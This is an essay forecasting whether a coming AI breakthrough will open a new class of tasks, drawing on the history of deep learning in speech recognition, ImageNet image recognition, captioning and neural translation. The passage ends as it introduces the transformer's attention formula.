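# Will an AI breakthrough in the next decade open a new class of tasks? The record of past shifts in machine learning

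## What the question asks and how a new class of tasks is recognised

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people, as older programs did. Since about 2010, most of its progress has come from one family of methods, neural networks. Researchers have several times applied these methods to problems that looked quite different from those on which they first succeeded. They used techniques from speech and image recognition in translation, and then in general language tasks. Progress has been much slower on other problems, such as handling objects with a robot. The earlier shifts to new kinds of problems are the main evidence for forecasting whether the next decade will bring another, but counting them requires some agreement on what qualifies as a shift.

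### Networks, training, benchmarks and scaling

A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights (or parameters), adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear operation. The final layer produces the output, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers. Vasant Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that in a vision network, the layers near the input tend to pick out lines, curves and colours, and later layers combine these into windows, doors or street signs.

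Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats over many examples. In supervised training, people provide the answers, for instance by labelling photographs. Language models do not need labels because they learn to predict the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word. They can therefore train on an enormous amount of writing before anyone adapts them to a particular use. This stage is called pretraining.

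A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that lets rival groups compare their methods. ImageNet, the benchmark most closely tied to the rise of deep learning, is a database of over 14 million images, and its yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 (Dotan and Milli, 2020, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*).

Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters while the basic method stays the same. Language models get better at predicting the next word as all three grow, and the gains are regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. A breakthrough is a new method or training recipe that changes what is possible. The two are hard to distinguish in practice. Dotan and Milli sketch two models whose performance curves cross, so that one does better with little data and the other does better with a lot. They compare deep learning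 to the second model, for computing power as well as for data. Such a scale-dependent gain can look unimpressive for years, until hardware is powerful enough for the method to outperform its rivals.

### Two readings of the question

"Will an AI breakthrough in the next decade open a new class of tasks?" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the ten years are a deadline, so a breakthrough must arrive and open a new class before about 2036. A method published in the ninth year that needed three more years to prove itself would come too late. On the second reading, we assume a breakthrough arrives about ten years from now, and the question is whether it would open a new class at any time after that.

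The chance that at least one breakthrough in a decade opens a new class of tasks can be much higher than the chance that a particular one does. Suppose, for illustration, that four breakthroughs arrive in a decade, early enough for their effects to appear within it, and that each independently has a one-in-three chance of opening a class. The chance that at least one does so is about 80%. A forecaster could sensibly be confident that the decade will bring a new class of tasks while doubting that a particular breakthrough in 2036 will open one.

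The forecast can be split into three quantities: the rate at which breakthroughs come, the share of them that open at least one new class, and the lag between a breakthrough and the opening. The deadline reading depends on all three. The other reading doesn't need the rate and depends almost entirely on the share, but it has the added difficulty that the classes still closed by 2036 may be the ones that nothing tried before could open.

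### What counts as a class, and when it opens

A class of tasks is a family of problems that share a kind of input, a kind of output and a test of success. In translation, for example, the input is text in one language, the output is text in another, and the test is a comparison with human translations. The incumbent is the approach that holds the best results before a learned method takes over. It may be hand-written rules, a physical simulation or an earlier kind of machine learning. The class opens when a learned method beats the incumbent on the accepted test and other groups can reproduce the win, so an impressive demonstration by a single laboratory is not enough.

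Four dates then describe each case:

- when researchers first published the core method;
- when the data and computing power that it needed existed;
- when it first beat the incumbent;
- when it became the standard tool.

The second date is there because a lag counted from publication can be misleading. Deep learning depends on what Dotan and Milli call prerequisites, including large datasets, graphics processors (which speed up the matrix multiplications inside a network) and software that calculates the weight adjustments automatically. A method may go unused because it lacks these, then succeed within a year or two of getting them. Forecasters should use the shorter interval if they expect the data and chips for the next method to be available already, and the longer one if they expect another long wait.

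Dotan and Milli argue that a method and the tests that favour it gain acceptance together, which complicates the idea of an "accepted test". On their account, the ImageNet contest of 2012 showed that deep learning was better at recognising images, but it also moved the field towards judging methods where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. A researcher who cared most about small datasets or about explaining a decision could have scored the same methods differently. The wins are still real, but the third date is most reliable where the test was in use before the new method, and less reliable where the winners helped to choose it.

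### Is captioning a picture a new class?

Writing a sentence that describes a photograph shows how much judgement goes into drawing boundaries between classes of tasks. Earlier systems detected objects in the picture and inserted their names into templates. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced this with a single network in two parts. The first part came from image recognition. It had already been trained to classify pictures, and it turned the photograph into a list of numbers. The second part came from machine translation. Translation systems of the time learned to maximise p(T|S), the probability of the correct translation T given the source sentence S, and produced the translation one word at a time. *Show and Tell* replaced the source sentence with an image I and maximised p(S|I), where S now stood for the caption.

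On Pascal, a set of 1,000 test photographs, the new system scored 59 on BLEU-1, which measures how many of the words in a machine's caption also occur in captions written by people. The best earlier score was 25, and people scored about 69. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) recount in a second *Show and Tell* paper that captioning had its own public competition a year later, in which the same group shared first place with a team from Microsoft Research.

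Catalogues disagree about whether image captioning is a vision task, a language task or something new. *TaskGalaxy* (2025), a large collection of visual tasks, puts caption generation under "Multimodal Translation", whereas *MEGA-Bench* (2024) has a separate heading for captioning. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) puts the closely related task of answering questions about an image under both vision and language. Software cannot always identify a test's task from the structure of the program either, so *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common format for benchmarks, requires whoever describes a test to declare its task.

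Captioning is a new class of tasks by the definition above, because its input, output and test, taken together, differ from those of image recognition and from those of translation. But it needed no breakthrough of its own, since both halves of the system already existed, so it counts among the classes that earlier breakthroughs opened. Its test changed along with the method. Some earlier work had systems rank ready-made captions, but once a machine could write captions tolerably well, Vinyals and colleagues urged the field to concentrate on evaluating generated ones.

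How finely tasks are divided matters as much as where the lines between them are drawn. Blagec and colleagues group AI tasks under 16 broad headings, which contain about 1,100 narrower ones. New classes open all the time at the narrow level, so the answer to the title question is trivially yes, but at the broad level they open rarely enough to be worth forecasting. Captioning is an awkward case that falls between the two levels.

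### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate for the future. The reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster counts as the same kind. Forecasters often call an estimate made this way an outside view, and one that reasons from the details of the case an inside view. *The Plan* (2022), a progress report on an AI safety research programme, gives both for a single project. For the inside view, its author extrapolated from how the work was going and privately expected to need about eight years. The more guarded outside view allowed for unpleasant surprises and the usual tendency to underestimate one's own projects. It gave somewhat better than even odds of success before human-level AI arrived, which the author then thought was most likely ten to fifteen years away.

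A forecast of breakthroughs in machine learning depends heavily on the choice of reference class, including the period it covers. An analysis by OpenAI, which Dotan and Milli reproduce, found that the computing power behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Including the decades before 2012 provides more history, but from conditions that no longer hold.

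People tend to call a method a "breakthrough" in hindsight, after it has turned out to matter, and a method that opened a new class of tasks very likely earned the name for that reason. If only those methods are counted, the share that open a new class will be near 100% by construction, which makes it useless as a forecast. The remedy is to identify breakthroughs by the change in method and then check what followed, and to keep in the record the classes of tasks where a new method arrived but did not displace the existing one.

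### Dhar's four paradigms, and the objection to the word

Dhar gives one list of large changes, using a framework borrowed from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the entry *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles inside a framework that they do not question. When results that the framework cannot explain accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and in the crisis that follows, a rival framework may replace it in what is called a paradigm shift.

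Dhar identifies four paradigms in AI. Expert systems, which lasted from the 1960s to the late 1980s, stored knowledge as IF/THEN rules that engineers extracted from specialists. One of them, Mycin, diagnosed blood diseases. Extracting the rules could take years, and rules that made sense individually did not work well together in large numbers. Machine learning avoided these problems by finding relationships in databases of past cases. People still had to describe each case in terms the machine could use, such as "large spots on the liver" for a medical scan. Deep learning removed much of that work by learning from raw images, sound and text. The most recent paradigm, which Dhar calls general intelligence, consists of large pretrained models such as those behind ChatGPT. People can use these models for many things they were not specifically trained to do.

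In each case, a bottleneck in the old approach showed what the new one had to fix, and each shift widened the range of problems AI could handle. The list has three shifts in roughly sixty years, a base rate of one every twenty years. That rate is uncertain because the idea of a paradigm doesn't settle how many shifts to count. In the later magazine version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar says that he leaves out the game-playing search programs of the 1950s and 1960s, although he describes them as the first generation of AI research; including them adds a fourth shift. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, credits prompting (steering a pretrained model with written instructions) with paradigm shifts of its own, whereas Dhar counts a single shift to pretrained models.

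Complaints of this kind are older than Kuhn's book. In a 1961 letter, James Conant, the Harvard president on whose course Kuhn had taught, warned him that readers might dismiss him for using the word "paradigm" as a "magic verbal wand". Kindi quotes this remark and several others in *Kuhn's Paradigms*. In her chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Margaret Masterman found at least twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book, from a textbook to a way of seeing. She sorted them into metaphysical outlooks, the shared habits of a scientific community, and concrete tools or models. Kuhn replied in part with a 1970 postscript, which stressed the paradigm as an exemplar, an admired solution that others copy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also meant his theory for natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, and AI is at least as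 much a branch of engineering. In the magazine version, Dhar acknowledges the dispute over the word and adopts it "in a generic sense".

Masterman was on Kuhn's side, however, and the sense of "paradigm" that she thought most original describes rather well how methods spread in machine learning. In this sense, a paradigm is a set of working habits that can guide research before any theory explains why they succeed. Dotan and Milli describe deep learning in much the same way. Researchers commit to a type of model because they take a few striking successes as a sign that it will do well elsewhere, and they have far less theory than Kuhn's physicists had.

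Shifts can't be counted reliably, because two careful historians could study the same sixty years and count three or five without either being wrong. Openings of new task classes are easier to identify. Each has an incumbent, a test and a year in which the incumbent lost, so a critic can check the scores.

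## Speech and images, 2009 to 2013

*Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, records that Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto trained a neural network to recognise speech in 2009, three years before the group entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest. In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio recalls that the first products, in 2012, were for understanding speech, and that applications for identifying the contents of images came shortly afterwards. Popular histories of deep learning still tend to begin with images. Lee's dates the boom from AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short note built around plots of benchmark scores, object detection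 improves before speech recognition.

### The incumbent in speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Researchers usually score it by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

For decades, speech recognisers worked in stages. The program first cut the recording into very short slices, called frames, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing its sound. An acoustic model then scored how well each frame fitted each of several thousand small units of speech. A typical unit was the beginning, middle or end of a speech sound, with separate versions for different neighbouring sounds, because the "a" in "cat" differs slightly from the "a" in "man".

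A hidden Markov model joined these units into sequences. It represents speech as a series of states that the listener cannot observe directly. At each frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, each with a certain probability, so one model can fit a word spoken slowly or quickly. A language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was, and a search procedure picked the sentence with the best combined score.

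Speech recognizers used Gaussian mixtures for acoustic scoring. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and a sum of enough of them can approximate almost any distribution of sounds. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM describe a Microsoft system with 9,304 states and a mixture of 40 Gaussians for each. They trace the approach to a training algorithm introduced nearly four decades earlier, which they call the biggest single advance the field had seen. Researchers had been refining these mixtures ever since, so any replacement had to beat the refined version.

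The mixtures, however, modelled speech inefficiently. Speech comes from a few moving parts, such as the tongue and lips, so the sounds people make occupy a thin, curved region within the space of all possible sounds, and it takes many bell curves to cover such a region. Hinton and colleagues compare this to describing the surface of a sphere, which takes a few numbers with the right kind of model but a very large number of simple Gaussians. The usual mixtures also gained little from using several frames at once, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and these mixtures work best on numbers that vary independently.

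### Replacing one part of the recogniser

The deep network took over the acoustic scoring and nothing else. It typically read a window of 11 frames and gave a probability for every state, given the sound. The hidden Markov model needed the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies the conversion:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

At any moment p(sound) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which state scores best and the program can ignore it. The program only has to divide the network's output for each state by how often that state occurs in the training data.

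The network's training labels came from an existing Gaussian system, which matched each recording to its transcript and labelled each frame with the state it belonged to. The network learned to reproduce these labels, so a more accurate Gaussian system led to a better network. A laboratory with a working recogniser could therefore try the new method without rebuilding the rest of its system, which probably helped the method spread.

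The idea was about twenty years old. Researchers around 1990 had used networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) to predict the states of a hidden Markov model. According to Hinton and colleagues, neither the hardware nor the training algorithms of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data, and the benefit of one layer was too small for networks to replace Gaussian mixtures. Speech recognition continued to use neural networks mainly as a source of extra inputs for Gaussian mixture systems.

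A method of training one layer at a time, which Bengio dates to 2006, revived them. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the patterns in the output of the layer below, an early form of pretraining. The researchers then trained the whole network on the labelled states.

### What the speech tests showed

The first successes came in 2009 on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences small enough for researchers to try many variations, but they weren't decisive. A six-layer network got 22.4% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best older method that Hinton and colleagues list. Other researchers achieved a similar improvement at about the same time with techniques borrowed from larger recognition systems, and a highly tuned Gaussian system reached 21.7%. The networks moved ahead, to 20.7%, when they received a less processed version of the sound. However, the test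 contained only 192 sentences, and gains on TIMIT had often failed to carry over to larger vocabularies.

The first success on a large vocabulary came on Microsoft's voice search data, where the network got 69.6% of sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian system. But outsiders could not easily check a result on a company's own data. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested a network on Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations. Their network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 33%.

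A year later, the four groups' joint paper collected results on five tasks. All figures except the hours are error rates in per cent.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
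| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Bing voice search (sentences wrong) | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |

The network made fewer errors in every comparison, but its margin varied considerably. On broadcast news, where the Gaussian system was very highly tuned, the relative reduction in errors was only about 7%. The 33% reduction on Switchboard needs careful interpretation because it compares two systems trained on the same 309 hours of speech, each making a single pass through the recording. The best Gaussian systems adapted to each speaker, made several passes and trained on nearly seven times as much speech, and together they had an error rate of 18.6%. The network roughly matched that on the first Switchboard test set, using much less data and a simpler procedure.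 On Google's task, it was well ahead of the existing system, which had more data.

Hinton and colleagues also break the Switchboard gain into steps, which helps explain the failure around 1990. A network with one hidden layer, reading one frame at a time, had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Letting it read five extra frames on each side cut the rate to 25.7%. Spreading the same number of weights (about 45 million) over seven hidden layers cut it to 19.6%. Better labels and some pruning cut it by about one more percentage point. Most of the gain came from depth, and earlier researchers had been unable to train deep networks.

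The layer-by-layer pretraining that had revived the field, by contrast, mattered little. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, though it helped more where labelled data were scarce. The researchers concluded in retrospect that choosing the initial weights carefully could bring similar savings in training time. By 2012 the people who had introduced pretraining to speech recognition were giving most of the credit to other parts of the system, although an observer in 2009 could easily have named it as the breakthrough.

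### Hand-designed features in computer vision

Image recognition had a different established method. Researchers wrote routines that measured chosen properties of small patches of a picture, such as the directions of edges. They summarised these measurements, called features, in a long list of numbers, then used a fairly simple learning method to sort the lists into categories. The winning entries in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, which find the boundary that divides two groups of examples by the widest margin.

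Many in the field regarded designing features as the point of the research. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The reviewers objected that such a network offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

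LeCun had developed the convolutional network, which learns its features from examples. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 96 filters, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program slides each filter across the photograph, and at each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, perhaps an edge at a certain angle. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the layer needs only about 35,000 weights, whereas connecting every input value separately to every output would take about 44 billion.

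Later layers apply their own filters to these maps. Between some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to an object's exact position. Training sets the filters along with the other weights, so nobody has to choose the patterns.

Banks were already using these networks to process cheques by the mid-1990s. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all the cheques deposited in the United States. But handwritten digits are small, simple images, and attempts to extend the method to larger and more complicated pictures went badly. Neural networks became useful for recognising handwriting more than fifteen years before they became useful for recognising objects in photographs, so success on one kind of image can be a poor guide to when success on the next will follow.

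### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. A document reader that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In between, the supply of labelled photographs had grown and the price of computing had fallen.

The photographs came from Fei-Fei Li, who began planning ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, held about 9,000 images. She wanted the new one to include every kind of object that people commonly encounter, and she and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where a large workforce does small paid tasks, cut this to two years. Few colleagues saw the need for the dataset. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said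 later. When her team published it in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk.

To attract more interest, Li's team turned part of ImageNet into a contest modeled on the PASCAL contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that PASCAL had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010, while the new contest had 1,000 categories and almost 1.5 million images. The main score was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph may show several objects while its label names only one.

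The computing power came from graphics processors. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its gaming chips for other calculations, but few customers showed much interest. Training a neural network suited these chips because it splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, cites a 2008 experiment in which a graphics processor ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times as fast as the best version on an ordinary processor. Dean, who leads research at Google, wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training networks with 64 processors instead of one. He now estimates that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990 to make real headway on hard problems, and that computers began to reach this level in about 2008.

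Hinton's group had learned from its speech work how useful these chips were. After presenting the 2009 results, Hinton wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but the company refused. His students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever later trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards in five to six days.

AlexNet also used some newer techniques. Its units applied the operation max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a test, a smaller network using this operation reached a given accuracy six times faster than one using the usual smooth curve. With 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, AlexNet could easily have memorised its examples, so the team also trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. A technique called dropout, which switches off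 randomly chosen units at each step of training, reduced memorisation further. These additions made a network of this size practical to train, but they would have been little use with the small datasets and slow processors of the 1990s.

### The size of the win

The Toronto team won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Other sources, including the textbook chapter in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), put AlexNet's error at 16.4%. Both figures are correct because the team submitted more than one version. The 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's own images. To reach 15.3%, the team added two networks that were first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The 16.4% figure is the better measure of the method because it leaves out the benefit of extra data,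 and it is still almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's error rate.

A lead can also be expressed in time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies have progressed, looks for discontinuities, meaning jumps in performance measured by the years of earlier progress that they equal. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on the scale. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and a short calculation from these scores reproduces all three answers:

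- On the plain error rate, progress before AlexNet was 2.4 points a year. AlexNet's 16.4% was 9.4 points below the 2011 winner, or 3.9 years of progress. One of those years had really passed, which leaves a jump of about 3.
- On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage cuts count as equal steps. The error fell by 8.5% in the first year and by 36% in the second, which is worth about five of the earlier steps, so the jump is about 4 years.
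- On the inverse scale, the measure is the number of images per mistake. This rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1, and the jump comes to about 6 years.

AI Impacts considers the second and third scales more plausible than the first, because reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet did not pass the group's ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity on any of these scales.

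These estimates are weak on either scale. The contest had run only twice before, and two results can't show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. The estimates also depend heavily on small differences in score. If the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point better, the jump on the plain scale would have been about 1.5 years, and if it had scored one point worse, the jump would have been more than 6. Russakovsky and colleagues also note that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, partly to remove some that were hard to locate within a picture. Some of the apparent progress that year may have come from this change.

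The gap to the runner-up is firmer evidence, because both teams were tested on the same images in the same year. Using the 16.4% figure, the winner's error rate was 37% lower than the runner-up's, close to the 33% reduction that Seide and colleagues had reported for speech the year before.

### How quickly the fields switched

Only one or two entries in the 2012 contest used deep learning. A year later, Russakovsky and colleagues report, the vast majority used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all teams did. Such a fast change is rare in any field. The contest made it unusually easy, since every entrant already had the data, two gaming graphics cards were enough for the training, and Krizhevsky's team had published its code. There was also a financial incentive, as Google paid $44 million within months of that team's win for a company that Hinton had formed with his two students.

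Scores kept improving after the switch. The winning error rate was 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, when it fell below the roughly 5% that a trained person achieves on the same task. It reached 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year. The AlexNet team had written in its paper that all its experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

There is no comparable count of entries for speech, but by the end of 2012 research groups at three large companies had reproduced the gain on their own tasks, and products were on sale. The four dates for the two classes are roughly as follows.

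| | Speech recognition | Recognising objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Core method published | about 1990 | late 1980s |
| Data and computing power available | about 2008 | 2009 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2011 | 2012 |
| Became the standard tool | about 2012 | 2013 |

Both openings came more than twenty years after publication, but about three years after the necessary data and computing power existed. In speech, the wait was mostly for computing power, because large collections of recordings had been available since the 1990s. Vision lacked both data and computing power, and the data came last, with ImageNet.

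The first row is the most open to dispute. If the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006 is taken as the core method, the lag for speech would be five years. Researchers later found that this pretraining was largely unnecessary, which supports the older date, but its early successes persuaded speech researchers to take deep networks seriously again.

The two columns are also less independent than they look. The same Toronto group worked on both problems, using the same make of chip and much of the same knowledge of how to train networks with many layers. When estimating a base rate, it is safer to count speech and images as one breakthrough that opened two classes of tasks than as two breakthroughs.

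## Translation and language, 2013 to 2020

AlexNet took in photographs cropped to one size and put out a list of 1,000 probabilities. Sentences vary in length, and a translation may have more or fewer words than the original. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) write in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* that deep networks had done very well on speech and images but were significantly limited by needing inputs and outputs of a fixed length. Speech researchers had avoided the problem by using the hidden Markov model to handle the sequence. That works because sounds come in the same order as the words they form, but translation often changes the order of the words.

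Word order matters within a sentence too. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a network that discards exact positions, as the pooling step in image networks does, would have trouble distinguishing them.

Labelled examples were also scarce for most language tasks. The contest version of ImageNet had 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the standard collection for training parsers, which work out a sentence's grammar, had about 40,000 sentences. Translation was the main exception, because bodies such as the European Parliament and the United Nations publish the same text in several languages. Their translators had in effect labelled hundreds of millions of words, which helps explain why translation opened before other language tasks.

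Another difficulty was turning words into numbers. Similar brightness values represent similar shades, but a word's position in a dictionary is almost unrelated to its meaning. Researchers solved this by giving each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, and adjusting it during training, so that words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In 2013, a program called word2vec made it possible to learn these vectors from unlabelled text with little computation.

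### One network in place of many parts

Phrase-based systems were the standard in machine translation. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table learned from existing translations, and used a language model to help pick the best combination. As in speech recognition, researchers first used neural networks to improve one part of the existing system, for instance by rescoring its candidate translations. In translation, however, the lasting change came when neural networks replaced the whole system.

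Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet, and his colleagues at Google used two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the vector of the current word and h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word. The first network, the encoder, read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, started from these numbers and produced French words one at a time, feeding each word back in as input for the next, until it produced an end marker. Both networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design from 1997 that carries information across long gaps better than simpler designs do.

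The usual test for translation is the full version of BLEU, which counts matching runs of words as well as single words and scores a perfect match as 100. On a public English-to-French test from 2014, five of these networks together scored 34.8. That beat a standard phrase-based system, which scored 33.3, but not the best entry in that year's contest, which scored 37.0. Each network took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors, roughly seven times the processor time that AlexNet needed.

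One of the most useful additions was simply to feed in the English words in reverse order, which raised the score of a single network from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues suspected that this made training easier by bringing the first few English words closer to the first few French ones, but they had no complete explanation.

### Attention on a short sentence

The encoder had to fit every sentence, however long, into the same few thousand numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this was a bottleneck and proposed a mechanism called attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation.

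Take the sentence "the man sleeps", which is "l'homme dort" in French. The scores below are invented for illustration.

1. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions and produces three vectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃, one for each English word. Each also carries some information about the neighbouring words.
2. Before the first French word, a small network compares the decoder's state with each vector and gives it a score, say 2 for "the", 1 for "man" and 0 for "sleeps".
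3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The decoder receives the average 0.67h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.09h₃ and uses it to choose a word.

The French for "the" may be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun that follows. Because the average includes "man", the decoder has the information to choose "l'". For the next word, the network computes new scores, and most of the weight moves to "man". Nobody has to mark which English word goes with which French one, because training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the system. When the trained system of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights correctly moved through the English words in reverse order.

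Attention raised the network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 under the same training conditions, and longer training raised it to 28.5, still well below the 33.3 of Moses, a standard phrase-based program. Much of the remaining gap came from rare words, because the network's vocabulary contained only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6.

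### Overtaking the phrase-based systems

The first neural system to beat the best phrase-based result on the English-to-French test scored 37.5 against 37.0. A series of additions then widened the lead. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports the gains from several of them for English to German: 1.3 points from reversing the source sentence, 1.4 from dropout, 2.8 from a basic form of attention and 0.9 from a refined one. Eight such networks together scored 23.0, a new record for that language pair.

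Human judges confirmed the change in 2016. At that year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main contest, neural systems significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in 8 of the 9 language directions they were entered in, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017). In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report that their university's entries came first or tied for first in 7 of 8 directions among systems that used only the contest's own data. They handled rare words by splitting them into pieces, and made extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary text from the target language back into the source language.

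The contest changed almost as quickly as ImageNet had. Only one team entered a neural system in 2015, and by 2017 every entry was neural, according to a count that *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) repeats from an earlier source.

Google also moved to a neural system in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, joined by attention. People fluent in both languages scored translations from the new system, Google's older phrase-based system and human translators on a scale of 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the averages were 5.43 for the new system, 4.89 for the old one and 5.50 for the human translators.

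The company summarised results like these as a 60% reduction in errors. That figure is based on how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed, which ranged from 58% for English to Chinese to 87% for English to Spanish. These are large improvements, but the test used isolated and fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, not longer passages.

In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues tuned their networks directly to raise the BLEU score and gained 0.8 points, but the human ratings did not improve. A higher BLEU score alone is therefore weak evidence of better translation. Neural translation's lead over phrase-based translation is better supported, because it appears in both BLEU scores and human ratings. On the public English-to-French test, people rated the neural translations 4.46 and the phrase-based ones 3.87.

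Neural networks' success in translation did not immediately carry over to similar tasks. Correcting a learner's grammar can be treated as translation from bad English into good English, but *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (May 2016) found that the older phrase-based method still performed better, although early neural results looked promising.

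### The transformer

Recurrent networks are slow to train because they must process the words of a sentence one at a time, in order, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that kept attention but removed recurrence.

In a transformer, attention also operates within a single sentence, where it is known as self-attention. From each word's vector, the network computes three new ones, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "man" in "the man sleeps", it multiplies the query for "man" with the key of each of the three words, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives three scores. Softmax turns them into weights, and the new vector is the weighted average of the three values. Written for all the words at once, the formula is:

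Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

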